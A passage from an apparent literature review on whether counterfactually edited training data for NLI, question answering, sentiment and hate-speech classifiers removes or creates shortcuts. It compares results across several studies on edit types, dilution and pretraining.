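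The larger training set showed almost no harm, which agrees with the linear models. With three labels, a feature that editors left alone keeps only 25% of its correlation with the label when half the examples are revisions, but 85% when a tenth are. The BoolQ sets also contained few revisions, at most 7% of their questions, so an unedited feature kept at least 85% of its correlation. The difference between NLI and BoolQ may therefore come as much from the proportion of revisions as from the tasks.

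Dilution also weakened the benefit. Training on insertions improved results on insertions by 7.6 points in the small set but only 0.9 in the large one. Still, training on any of the three diluted sets beat training on unedited text by 1.5 to 2.0 points on a test set combining all the edit types. Mixing a small share of narrow edits into ordinary text seems mildly useful and fairly safe.

Joshi and He selected the version of each model that scored best on held-out examples of the edit type it was trained on, which favours that type over the others. Each test score also averages performance on original and revised sentences, so a low score could mean that the model misclassified the revised sentences or that it had become worse on the originals.

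### Adding edit types, then adding edits

Real collections mix edit types, so Joshi and He also measured how the mixture affects accuracy on MultiNLI. They kept the training set at 700 originals and 700 revisions, started with only insertions, and added one edit type at a time until they had all six. Accuracy rose as they added types, and training on all six gave higher accuracy than training on 1,400 unedited pairs. The rise cannot come from having more source sentences, because the number of originals stayed the same.

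The accuracy gain from mixing edit types might still come from having fewer insertions. Since insertions transferred worst, replacing some of them with almost any other type should have raised accuracy, whether or not variety helps. Joshi and He report only one order of adding types, and accuracy might have stayed flat if they had started with phrase replacements. The mixed set would have to beat the best single type to show that variety itself helps, but they give no MultiNLI scores for single types other than insertions.

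When they then varied the amount of data, the edits did better than the unedited pairs on MultiNLI only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. In larger sets, the unedited pairs did better. The six-type mixture's success with small training sets is therefore compatible with the result of Huang and colleagues, who used all 8,300 examples and found no benefit.

Joshi and He argue that the crossover happens because new unedited pairs keep bringing in new causal features, whereas new edits mostly change features that earlier edits had already changed. This is plausible, but the six edit types are too coarse to confirm it, since a few hundred edits are enough to include them all. A proper check would count how many different facts the edits change as the collection grows.

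For BoolQ, Joshi and He tested on yes/no questions from MultiRC, another collection of questions about passages of text. One answer is more common than the other in this test, so they used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Models trained on edited and unedited data scored about the same at around 1,000 examples. Adding more edits lowered the score, and they suspect this was because the model overfitted to a few edit types.

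Khashabi and colleagues, who collected these edits, had instead found that training on more of them consistently raised RoBERTa's accuracy, especially on questions edited by experts and on BoolQ's own test questions. They held the number of question groups at 1,000 and allowed up to four versions of each question, so the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 questions. Joshi and He followed them in testing on MultiRC, but that test had only 260 questions, so chance can move a score by about three points. The decline with more BoolQ edits is therefore weaker evidence than the crossover on MultiNLI, which has thousands of test pairs.

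### Why another group found a benefit

In February 2023, Fan and colleagues wrote that edits "cannot always outperform" the same amount of unedited data. In October, they reached a more favourable conclusion from the same comparison: edits generally did better in both sentiment and NLI, except for a Bi-LSTM on NLI. Both papers report the same NLI scores with edits, so the change may be mostly in emphasis.

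For RoBERTa, the disagreement with Joshi and He must come from the baselines, because the model's MultiNLI scores after training on edits were similar in the two studies, at 71.0% and 70.0%. Joshi and He's model scored 73.8% after training on unedited pairs, whereas the equivalent model in the other study must have scored below 71% if training on edits beat it. For BERT, the scores with edits also differ, at 63.5% and 60.2%.

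Much of the gap could come from which unedited pairs were sampled, since resampling them moved Joshi and He's baseline by up to five points on some edit types. The training procedures also differ. Fan and colleagues selected the version of each model that did best on the training set, which offers little protection against overfitting, while the other two teams used held-out examples to select theirs. The comparison by Huang and colleagues, which showed no advantage for the edits, deserves the most weight because they drew five samples of unedited pairs and made 20 runs with varied settings in each round of training.

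### Edits to gender words and identity terms

For sexism and hate speech, Sen and colleagues (2021) grouped edits by the words changed rather than by grammatical form. One training set contained edits to the most obvious words (gender words for sexism and identity terms for hate speech). Another contained edits that left those words alone, and a third contained equal numbers of each. They left sentiment out of this comparison because nearly every edit to a film review changes an emotion word.

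They trained BERT on sets of equal size in which edits made up 10% to 20% of the texts, and tested it on messages from other sources. Edits to gender words worked best for sexism, especially at the higher proportions, but a mixture of edit types worked best for hate speech.

Larger shares of unsorted edits improved performance in both tasks. Sen and colleagues measured this with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. When edits made up a quarter of the sexism data, macro F1 on messages from elsewhere rose from 0.56 to 0.66. When edits made up half of the hate-speech data, it rose from 0.63 to 0.66.

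However, a model can reach a higher F1 and still overreact to particular words. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested similar models on posts that contain gender words. After training with the unsorted edits, BERT missed 33% of sexist posts, down from 64%, but wrongly flagged 37% of harmless posts, up from 16%. Gender-word edits may have done well in the earlier comparison partly because they made models more likely to label a post sexist.

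They also compared the edit types when edits made up 20% of the training data. On HateCheck, a set of test cases written to expose mistakes in hate-speech detectors, using only edits to the obvious words produced the most false alarms in both tasks. For hate speech, mixing edit types reduced false alarms without lowering F1. This is some evidence that varied edits help, but it concerns overreliance on the edited words rather than neglect of the unedited ones.

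The hate-speech runs were in any case unlikely to show much neglect of features that editors left alone. When the two labels are equally common and 10% to 20% of the texts are edited, such a feature keeps 60% to 80% of its correlation with the label.

### Fewer situations, wrong labels or earlier learning

Training on pairs reduces the number of situations a model sees, which alone could make the baseline better. Huang and colleagues suggest that even the gain from adding edits to the 1,700 NLI originals may come from more varied wording, since the edits roughly doubled the number of distinct four-word sequences.

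The edit-trained models each learned from 700 originals, so comparing them with one another removes this difference. On word replacements, the model trained on word replacements beat the one trained on insertions by 11.9 points in the main experiment and 10.7 with fresh samples. On insertions, the model trained on insertions won by 10.7 and 4.9 points, respectively. A shortage of situations cannot explain this reversal, so what a model learns depends on the type of edit. The shortage could still explain why some of these models did worse than the baseline.

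Khashabi and colleagues changed the number of situations more directly. They kept the training set at 3,700 questions but replaced separate questions with 951 groups of up to four versions each. RoBERTa's accuracy did not change on two of the three test sets. Either the lost situations mattered little for BoolQ, or the benefit of the edits made up for losing them. Grouping each question with rewordings that keep the same answer would help tell these explanations apart, because it would reduce the number of situations without flipping any labels.

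Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason that the models trained on word replacements and insertions transferred poorly to other types of edit. About one in six of the human NLI revisions that Chen and colleagues checked did not have the intended label, which could hurt results. But random errors of this kind should hurt a model on every type of edit, including the type it was trained on, and these models did well on the types they were trained on.

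The BoolQ edits also went through two rounds of checks. In the first, three workers answered each question and could reply that the paragraph did not give the answer. In the second, workers judged each question without seeing the other versions. Khashabi and colleagues removed questions on which the workers disagreed. If more BoolQ edits do lower accuracy on MultiRC, wrong labels are probably not the cause.

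Bad labels are a bigger problem in machine-written edits. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, removing edits that copied the original or were in the wrong language improved the trained classifiers overall. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had language models revise each edit until a classifier changed its prediction, and found that better edits were associated with larger gains from training. Neither result separates the effect of quality from that of coverage, which would require comparing sets of edits with equally accurate labels but different amounts of variety.

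Pretraining may also have taught a model the features that the edits are meant to reveal. If so, edits should help less as pretraining improves, and Fan and colleagues' scores fit that prediction. The table gives average accuracy on data from other sources, before and after adding the human edits to the originals.

| Model | Sentiment, originals only | Sentiment, with edits | NLI, originals only | NLI, with edits |
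|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 62.8% | 70.6% | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| BERT | 85.4% | 88.4% | 54.3% | 63.5% |
| RoBERTa | 90.3% | 91.6% | 67.9% | 71.0% |

The gain for sentiment falls from 7.8 points for the Bi-LSTM, which is not a pretrained language model, to 3.0 for BERT and 1.3 for RoBERTa. For NLI, it falls from 9.2 points for BERT to 3.1 for RoBERTa. The Bi-LSTM barely did better on NLI than guessing, which gives about 33%. These comparisons are limited because the augmented sets are larger than the originals alone and the stronger models had less room to improve.

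Joshi and He's size-matched comparison shows the same direction: BERT gains half a point and RoBERTa loses 3.8 points. They suggest that RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data, can already learn from unedited text much of what the edits would teach it. This can explain why a gain disappears. It can also explain a loss if unedited pairs reveal features that the edits miss, but in that case partial coverage is still part of the explanation. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

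On word replacements, RoBERTa scored 7.3 points lower when trained on insertions than when trained on unedited pairs in the main experiment, and 4.0 points lower with fresh samples. This shows that pretraining did not supply everything RoBERTa needed, because otherwise the choice between the two kinds of training data would have made little difference.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this transfer test on text with models from 2025 or 2026. *COFFEQA* (2026), which uses edited questions to help a smaller language model learn from a larger one, notes that fine-tuning large language models on such edits "has received limited attention". Much of the recent work uses new language models to write the edits and then trains older classifiers on them.

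In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Qwen2.5, Gemma3 and Llama3.3 wrote edits used to train a multilingual version of BERT. Adding their English edits to English training data raised BERT's accuracy on ordinary English NLI pairs by 1.2 to 3.0 points, depending on which model wrote the edits. The comparison did not control for the larger training set or separate the edits by type.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) had GPT-5-mini rewrite SNLI premises by changing only the subject, action or setting. He kept an edit only if every AI judge approved it. He then trained ELECTRA-Small on 14,631 originals, their 14,631 revisions, and as many ordinary SNLI pairs as those two groups combined, so revisions made up a quarter of the training set. He drew a new sample of ordinary pairs for each pass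 through the data.

After this training, the classifier labelled both versions correctly in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. Counting a test pair as correct only when both answers are right avoids the problem of averaging originals and revisions. But the test edits came from the same process as the training edits, so the improvement is like the one Joshi and He's insertion-trained model showed on insertions. Román Jaimes did not test whether the improvement carries over to edits that change a number or add a negation.

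## Which shortcuts the edits remove, leave in place or create

Besides leading models to neglect unedited evidence, narrow edits might fail to remove shortcuts as intended. The edits have removed some shortcuts, left others partly intact and added a few new ones. Not all of these failures come from a lack of variety in the edits.

### Film genres and other irrelevant words

Sen and colleagues (2021) trained two versions of a logistic regression, another classifier that adds up a weight for each word, on film reviews. They trained one on original reviews only and the other on an equally large set in which half the reviews were human revisions. The paper lists only the twenty heaviest words for each label, so if a word is missing from a list, the table below gives a limit on its weight. Positive weights count towards a positive review.

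| Word | Trained on originals | Trained on originals and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| "great" | 3.28 | 4.38 |
| "best" | 1.48 | 2.33 |
| "bad" | −3.63 | −3.45 |
| "horror" | −2.48 | weaker than −1.06 |
| "romantic" | 1.86 | below 0.77 |
| "fun" | 1.37 | below 0.77 |
| "enjoyed" | 1.17 | below 0.77 |
| "not" | weaker than −1.07 | −2.85 |

"Horror" and "romantic" each lost more than half their weight, as the argument for pairing predicts. But "fun" and "enjoyed", which are genuine praise, also lost at least a third of theirs. The linear models predict such losses for real evidence that editors often leave alone, although the paper doesn't report how often editors changed these two words. The settings are unlikely to explain the losses, because the paper lists a looser limit on the size of the weights for the version with revisions.

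The word "not" gained weight, probably because three quarters of the review edits add or remove a negation. A model that only adds up word weights can at most treat "not" as a sign of a negative review, which is wrong for "not bad at all".

Sen and colleagues counted how many of the words each model weighted most heavily were core words, which express the thing the model should detect. They took the core words from the lists they had used to sort the edits. Training with revisions raised the share of core words among them, clearly for sentiment and hate speech and less for sexism.

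This measure is partly circular, because a model that learns whatever editors change will score well on it. Sen and colleagues tried a second list of the 100 words that best predicted the label in data from another source and were common in both sources. On this list, the advantage was much smaller for sentiment and sexism. For hate speech, the model trained on originals did better once the comparison went far enough down the ranking. The second list is crude too, since it includes "elvis" for sentiment. Still, the evidence that edits remove irrelevant words is stronger than the evidence that they lead a model to the right words.

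### What the hypothesis gives away

One shortcut in NLI is easy to test for by giving a model only the hypothesis, as Kaushik and colleagues did with a Bi-LSTM. Without the premise, the model has no legitimate way to tell whether the hypothesis follows from it, so any accuracy above guessing must come from habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.

| Training data, hypotheses only | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on revised hypotheses |
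|---|---|---|
| None (always gives the commonest label) | 34.7% | 34.6% |
| 8,300 original pairs | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| 8,300 original and revised pairs | 44.0% | 43.2% |
| 6,600 revised pairs | 32.4% | 33.4% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 69.0% | 53.2% |

Adding the revisions removed nearly two thirds of the advantage over always giving the most common label. The rest probably comes from the revised hypotheses. The premise edits pair each original hypothesis with all three labels, so those copies don't help predict the label. But the two revised hypotheses appear only once each, so any habits their editors had remain in the data.

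In the last row of the table, a model trained only on half a million unedited hypotheses still labeled 53.2% of the revised hypotheses correctly. The editors evidently gave away the label in some of the same ways as the original writers.

Kaushik and colleagues instead attribute the surviving advantage mainly to the original pairs, because it disappears when the model is trained only on the revisions. But without the original pairs, each original hypothesis appears only with the two labels it did not originally have. This would push the model away from the usual cues and offset the cues in the revised hypotheses.

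If this reading is right, editing premises is safer than editing hypotheses, at least for this shortcut. Román Jaimes chose examples containing the pairs of adjacent words that best predicted a label, and had only the premises rewritten. Those pairs then appear with two conflicting labels, and the edits cannot add new cues to the hypothesis, though they could still add them to the premise.

### Too few revisions

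When revisions are few, a word that the edits leave unchanged keeps most of its correlation with the label. Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on their mixture of 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions and tested them on revised reviews. A model that depends on unchanged words like "horror" will tend to give these reviews their old label.

| Model | 19,000 originals | 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 1,700 originals and 1,700 revisions |
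|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 60.9% | 76.2% | 87.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 42.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| ELMo | 64.3% | 84.6% | 92.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | 68.0% | 79.5% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 88.3% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

Both mixtures contain the same number of revisions, so the models in the last two columns had equal chances to learn the words that editors use. The mixtures differ in how many unedited reviews dilute those revisions. Naive Bayes was hurt most because it counts how often each word occurs with each label, and 1,700 reviews barely change counts from 19,000. A support vector machine depends mainly on the reviews that are hardest to separate. Edited reviews probably make up a disproportionate share of those, which would explain why so few of them helped it so much more than they helped Naive Bayes.

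The balance made little difference to BERT. Its two scores with revisions differ by about six of the 488 test reviews, which could easily be chance. It also reached 88.3% without seeing any revisions, so it relied little on genre words and similar patterns to begin with. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining included plenty of text where those patterns did not hold.

On original reviews, every model except Naive Bayes scored three to seven points higher when trained on the larger mixture than on the small balanced set. Someone with many unedited reviews and few revisions must therefore choose between accuracy on familiar text and freedom from shortcuts, and for weaker models the tradeoff is large. Narrow edits don't cause this tradeoff, because unedited reviews would dilute complete edits just as much.

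Pretraining on more text hasn't solved the problem in general. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) note that large language models can also exploit correlations that fail outside their training data. They use edits in the opposite way from Kaushik and colleagues. A second model rewrites each test example to change the shortcut, and the final answer is a weighted average of the main model's predictions across the rewritten versions.

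Matton and colleagues prove that the best shortcut-free predictor can be built this way. However, the right weights depend on the training data and cannot, in general, be worked out from the trained model and unlabeled test examples. Their method also requires someone to name the shortcut, whereas label-flipping edits can cancel shortcuts nobody has named if there are enough edits.

### Signs that a text has been edited

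A flexible model that recognises revisions could still avoid this cancellation. BERT identified revised film reviews with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for Naive Bayes and 67.4% for a support vector machine. Revised NLI sentences were much harder to identify. BERT's accuracy was 64.8% when editors had changed the premise and 69.7% when they had changed the hypothesis, while always answering "revised" would have given 66.7%.

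Kaushik and colleagues did not test whether their sentiment models used this. In the film reviews, at least, recognising a text as a revision does not directly indicate its label, because the revisions are split evenly between positive and negative.

The sexism data lack this protection because their edits go in only one direction. Every revision in the training set has the label "non-sexist", so any word typical of editors becomes a cue for that label. In the logistic regression that Sen and colleagues trained with revisions, "adults", "kids", "rookie", "grownups" and "elders" were all among the twenty strongest signs that a statement was not sexist. None of them was on the list for the model trained on originals. They look like the words editors put in place of "women" or "girls", and the word "kids" in a sexist remark about women and their kids would now push the model towards the label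 "non-sexist".

The hate-speech data has a similar list, even though its editors worked in both directions. "Food", "cars", "cats", "dogs" and "foxes" became signs of a harmless message, presumably because editors put them where a group of people had been. A sentence calling foxes vermin is harmless, but the word "foxes" in a message about immigrants doesn't indicate whether that message is hateful. These shortcuts are new and result from a narrow habit of editing. Editors would have had less need for substitute nouns if they had changed the claim as often as its target.

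Sen and colleagues varied the share of revisions in the training data. As that share rose, logistic regression improved on messages from other sources until there were roughly as many revisions as originals, then got worse. They suggest that the models had begun to learn cues peculiar to edited text, but shortcuts that reverse direction once revisions outnumber originals would produce the same decline.

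### Negation and contradiction

NLI models tend to associate words such as "no" and "never" in the hypothesis with contradiction, because crowd workers often negate something in the premise when they need to write a false statement. Joshi and He found that contradictions were the largest group among the original NLI examples with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis, and made up an even larger share of such examples after the human edits.

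That increase is surprising, because the premise edits lower the share of contradictions among examples with a negated hypothesis. Suppose that 100 originals have a negated hypothesis and 60 of them are contradictions. With the revised premises added, each hypothesis appears once with each label, so only 100 of the 300 examples are contradictions. To bring the share back above 60%, the hypothesis editors would have to write more than 200 contradictions with a negated hypothesis, even if they never used a negation for any other label.

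The few negation edits can tie negation to contradiction only because negation is rare in captions of everyday scenes. Editors inserted "no" to turn entailments into contradictions and deleted it to do the reverse, as in the case of the man with glasses. Both kinds of edit are correct and minimal, and both leave "no" in the contradiction but not in the entailment.

Joshi and He then tested RoBERTa on two sets of MultiNLI examples that break the pattern. The first set adds the phrase "and false is not true" to hypotheses, which changes no labels. Accuracy on this set was 57.5% after training on unedited pairs and 49.6% after training with edits. The second set contains ordinary pairs whose hypotheses include a negation but do not contradict the premise. Accuracy on this set was 63.3% after training on unedited pairs and 55.7% after training with edits.

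Part of this gap is unrelated to negation, since RoBERTa was also 3.8 points worse on ordinary MultiNLI pairs when trained with the edits. If these were the same models, only about half of the 7.9-point gap comes from greater sensitivity to "not". The second set contains no contradictions, so a model that had become more likely to answer "contradiction" in general would also do badly on it.

Huang and colleagues provide a better control by comparing RoBERTa trained on the full augmented set with RoBERTa trained on only its 1,700 original pairs. Adding the 6,600 revisions raised accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs but lowered it on pairs with the added phrase. The drop cannot be due to a general decline, because accuracy on ordinary pairs rose, or to a shortage of varied text, because the larger set contains all the text of the smaller one. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened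 an association already present in the originals, which is what Joshi and He later found when they counted labels.

This harm does follow from narrow editing, in the sense that editors used several kinds of change but kept one of them mostly for one label. More edits of the same sort would not reduce it, and recruiting more writers would help only if their habits differed. Gardner and colleagues model a writer's bias as a tendency to discard some examples. Suppose there are two labels, and a writer who thinks of an example with "not" and the less usual label discards it with probability *r*. The share of examples containing "not" that have the usual label is then 1 / (2 − *r*), or two thirds when *r* is 0.5, however many examples the writer produces.

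Forbidding negation might not help either. Feder and colleagues warn that people told to avoid it when rewriting NLI examples may rely on another kind of edit instead, which then becomes the new shortcut.

### Copied words and entailment

Another familiar shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever most words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Joshi and He found that, among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise, the share labeled entailment was higher after the edits than before.

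The task itself makes this more likely. Cutting an unsupported detail such as "while camping" makes a hypothesis true and leaves mostly words copied from the premise. Making a hypothesis false or uncertain usually means adding something new, such as replacing a lecture hall with a soccer field. Premise edits have a similar effect. One worker deleted the mention of a girl's pocket from a premise, so the premise no longer established that her tennis ball was in her pocket, and the word "pocket" in the hypothesis no longer had a match.

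An editor could break the association only by changing the meaning while keeping the words, for example by turning "the judge thanked the lawyer" into "the lawyer thanked the judge". The instructions did not require this, and changing a noun is quicker and gives an equally valid result.

It is unknown whether the stronger association harmed the models. The usual test is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built in 2019 from sentence pairs with heavy word overlap. On its pairs without entailment, Joshi and He's models scored below 10% with or without the edits, and Huang and colleagues' models stayed below 3%. These scores had little room to fall, so they can't show whether the edits made the models worse. The edits clearly didn't remove the shortcut, but the evidence that they strengthened it comes from the data, not from the models' behaviour.

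Negation and overlap have attracted attention because they are strong and easy to name, but Gardner and colleagues also found many weaker associations in SNLI, including between entailment and the words "there" and "near". When they gave a model single-word inputs, its probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the words most strongly tied to that label than for the words least strongly tied to it. In the human edits, "there" and "near" were among the words workers inserted most often, both when turning entailed hypotheses into neutral ones and when doing the reverse. These two words therefore seem less closely tied to one label in the edits than negation is, though nobody has run the full comparison for all the weaker associations.

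### The right words without their context

Some errors come from relying too heavily on a word that is relevant to the label. Most sexist posts mention women, but so do many harmless ones, including complaints about sexism. Sen and colleagues (2022) measured how well models distinguish the two, using posts from other sources that contain gender words or identity terms, along with the test cases in HateCheck. They counted false alarms (harmless texts that a model flagged) and misses (harmful texts that it did not flag).

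| Task and test | Model | False alarms, originals only | False alarms, with edits | Misses, originals only | Misses, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts | BERT | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| | Logistic regression | 19% | 29% | 71% | 56% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| | Logistic regression | 32% | 60% | 65% | 32% |
| Hate speech, posts | BERT | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
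| | Logistic regression | 12% | 31% | 93% | 53% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| | Logistic regression | 45% | 50% | 47% | 28% |

Training with edits reduced misses in all eight rows and raised false alarms in seven. A model can produce this pattern just by flagging more texts, without learning anything. Averaging the two error rates helps to distinguish that from learning. For BERT on the sexism posts, the average fell from 40% to 35%, so the model learned something from the edits as well as becoming readier to flag. On the sexism cases in HateCheck, the average stayed at about 45% because a rise in false alarms offset the fall in misses.

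The weights from the 2021 paper suggest how the false alarms arise. After training with edits, the weight of "women" as a sign of sexism rose from 3.67 to 6.08, and that of "woman" from 2.39 to 4.31. Most editors took out the gender word, so in the harmless half of the training set, many texts that didn't mention women replaced ordinary posts that might have.

Sen and colleagues found a related pattern in 2023, when they estimated how easily a model could learn the label of each edit in a pool written by people and machines. Sexism edits that deleted gender words were easier to learn than average, probably because the edited text no longer had anything to do with gender. Hateful edits that added identity words were also easier. The researchers attribute this to how common it is to make a message hateful by adding such words, and warn that it strengthens the link between mentioning a group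 and hate.

Two features of the sexism experiment make it harder to blame the false alarms on limited edit diversity. Editing in only one direction would tie gender words to sexism even if the editors had varied the harmless versions more, because no edit turns a harmless statement about women into a sexist one. The share of sexist posts also rose, from about 44% in the originals to 50% in the set with edits. That should make a model slightly more likely to flag a post, but hardly by enough to more than double BERT's false alarms.

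The hate speech data avoids both complications, because its editors worked in both directions and its labels were close to balanced throughout. BERT's false alarm rate on posts still rose from 36% to 43%. This rise is smaller than the one in the sexism data, which suggests that one-sided editing accounts for some of the damage there, although the two tasks also had different editors and different test posts.

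### Why false alarms fell on HateCheck

BERT's hate-speech result on HateCheck is the exception, with false alarms falling from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues found that the cases only the model trained on originals got wrong included friendly statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They point out that 55% of the hate-speech edits change an emotion word, which may have trained BERT to distinguish kind from hostile messages about a group.

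In the logistic regression trained on originals, the strongest sign of hate speech was "love", with a weight of 11.32, and the strongest sign of a harmless message was "fucking". The originals came from a project in which people wrote messages to fool existing detectors, which would explain these odd associations. Neither word was on the lists of strongest words after training with edits. If so, the edits mainly removed a strange shortcut in the original data, and a set of originals without it would have shown less improvement.

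Logistic regression lost the same shortcut, but its false alarm rate on HateCheck rose from 45% to 50%. It cannot represent how "adore" changes the significance of "Muslims", so after losing the shortcut it put more weight on the names of groups. BERT can combine the two words, and it can learn to do so from edits that keep the group but change how the message treats it.

### Mixing the edits

If overreliance comes from always changing the same words, a mixture of edits should reduce it. The HateCheck comparison described earlier supports this for hate speech. The 2022 paper gives exact figures for the same models only on texts from the same source as the training data, and again only on those with gender or identity words.

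| Task and model | False alarms, obvious words edited | False alarms, other words edited | False alarms, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 29% | 27% | 25% |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 35% | 23% | 25% |
| Hate speech, BERT | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 15% | 2% | 12% |

The mixture always did better than edits to the obvious words, but in three of the four rows, editing only the other words did better still. The benefit may come from having fewer edits to gender words and identity terms rather than from variety itself. The hate-speech figures are also fragile because that test contained only 40 harmless texts, so the difference between 8% and 2% is two texts. On posts from other sources, the ranking of the edit types was unclear.

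Current models make far fewer of these mistakes. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models on HateCheck, using a prompt that described the task. Their accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless cases, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%, compared with about 71% for BERT trained on originals only and 90% for BERT trained with edits. The four models also scored between 91.7% and 94.8% on the film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, with originals and revisions combined. Both datasets have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. Sen and colleagues suspected the same of ChatGPT in 2023, after it did well on older tests and poorly on a recent one.

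Wang and Song also compared groups on 421 sentence templates that differ only in the group they name. On these, the differences in false alarms mostly disappeared, but a difference in misses remained. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In their explanations, they often treated a sentence such as "I really can't stand women like you" as a dislike of one person. Supplying a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. In statements about women, these two models therefore give the mention of women too little weight, which is the reverse of the problem that the sexism edits produced.

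## Widening the edits with better prompts for people and with language models

If narrow editing habits are the problem, a training set with more kinds of edit should produce a better classifier than an equally large set with fewer kinds, provided that its labels are as accurate and its sentences as readable. Joshi and He found such an improvement on MultiNLI when they mixed more edit types into a set of fixed size, but they could only recombine edits that people had already written. Some researchers have since kept the narrow edits and changed the training loss. Others have tried to get a wider range of edits by giving people more material to work from or by having a language model do the editing. Most attempts to widen the range also changed the number of edits, the accuracy of their labels or the amount of text they altered, so a higher score doesn't always mean that variety helped.

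### Showing editors other sentences

People tend to make the first change that works, so Dixit and colleagues tried showing them other possibilities. They asked editors to rewrite the hypothesis in 200 sentence pairs from MultiNLI, turning an entailment into a contradiction or the reverse. One group saw only the pair, while the other also saw three sentences that a search program had picked because they might contain a useful phrase.

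One hypothesis was that the speaker had recently read *The Journals of Lewis and Clark*. An editor who didn't see the retrieved sentences wrote that the speaker skipped reading the book, and an editor who saw them wrote that the speaker had never heard of it. Another hypothesis was that someone rarely calls. Without the retrieved sentences, this became "You always call", and with them it became a remark about the big phone bill the person runs up. Dixit and colleagues conclude that editors who saw the retrieved sentences relied less on negation and antonyms, but they support this with examples, not a count. They did measure how far the edits departed from the originals, and found an edit distance of 0.77 with the retrieved sentences and 0.48 without. Self-BLEU, which falls as two texts share fewer word sequences, was 0.09 with them and 0.31 without.

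The two groups also differed in who wrote the edits. Crowd workers made poor edits when they had to use the retrieved sentences, so Dixit and colleagues gave that job to computer science graduate students and the other job to crowd workers. The students might have written more inventive edits even without the retrieved sentences. The instructions probably don't explain the difference, because both groups were told to be creative and not just use negations or antonyms.

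The printed examples vary more in wording than in content. Skipping a book and never having heard of it both contradict the claim that the speaker read it, and both edits about phone calls contradict the claim that the calls are rare. The equivalent in the pizza example would be to replace "eating" with more varied verbs but never change "two". Dixit and colleagues didn't train a classifier on these 200 edits, so it is unknown whether the extra variety would improve a classifier's performance.

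### Giving a language model words to use

The search program is part of CORE, which Dixit and colleagues built to make edits without people. It uses two BERT models trained to match a text with sentences that have the opposite label and to reject paraphrases. For film reviews, Dixit and colleagues trained the models on the human edits of Kaushik and colleagues, and the program then searched about eight million sentences from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. CORE gives GPT-3 the main words of the best matches and an instruction to reverse the review's sentiment with small changes that use a few of those words.

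Dixit and colleagues added about 1,700 texts from each of several sources to the full IMDb training set and trained DeBERTa, a model slightly newer than RoBERTa. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on reviews that experts or crowd workers had edited.

| Added to the IMDb reviews | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Expert edits | Crowd workers' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
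| Unedited film reviews from Amazon | 69.7% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieved words | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 83.4% | 86.2% |
| CORE edits | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 84.6% | 86.4% |

The same language model produced CORE's edits and GPT-3's own edits, from the same reviews and in equal numbers. The retrieved words raised accuracy by more than two points on tweets and SST-2 but not on Yelp. Training on CORE's edits also gave higher accuracy than training on the human edits on all three test sets, which fits the prediction. This is surprising because 41% of CORE's edits in a sample had the wrong label. But the edits made up only about 6% of the training set, which limits the harm from wrong labels.

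With so few edits, the experiment is only a weak test of whether narrow edits hide evidence about the features they leave alone. A feature that no human editor changed would still keep about 87% of its correlation with the label. CORE's advantage must therefore come mostly from what its edits add, which includes new content as well as variety. The edit distance was 0.51 for CORE and 0.16 for human editors. In one extreme case, CORE replaced a short complaint about a long, boring and blasphemous film with two sentences about perfection and clean memories, which adds new text much as an extra review would.

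The unedited Amazon reviews were meant to show how much extra text helps. But adding them lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 11.5 points, far more than a 7% addition of similar reviews could plausibly do, so this baseline is hard to trust.

Dixit and colleagues made a better comparison in a second experiment. They trained on 6,000 sentences from SST-2, then replaced 2,000 of them with edits from CORE or from Polyjuice. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of related sentences so that a user could choose the type and place of each edit. Polyjuice edits don't always flip the label, so people have to label them.

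| Training set | Tweets | Yelp | IMDb | Expert edits | Crowd workers' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 unedited sentences | 75.4% | 86.8% | 80.4% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 4,000 unedited, 2,000 from Polyjuice | 75.9% | 85.5% | 81.1% | 84.7% | 88.2% |
| 4,000 unedited, 2,000 from CORE | 75.1% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% |

When the sets of edits were the same size, neither kind changed accuracy on ordinary text by more than about a point. Both helped on edited reviews, and the Polyjuice edits helped more, perhaps because their labels were correct. CORE was also at a disadvantage because its search program was trained on full IMDb reviews, not on SST-2's single sentences.

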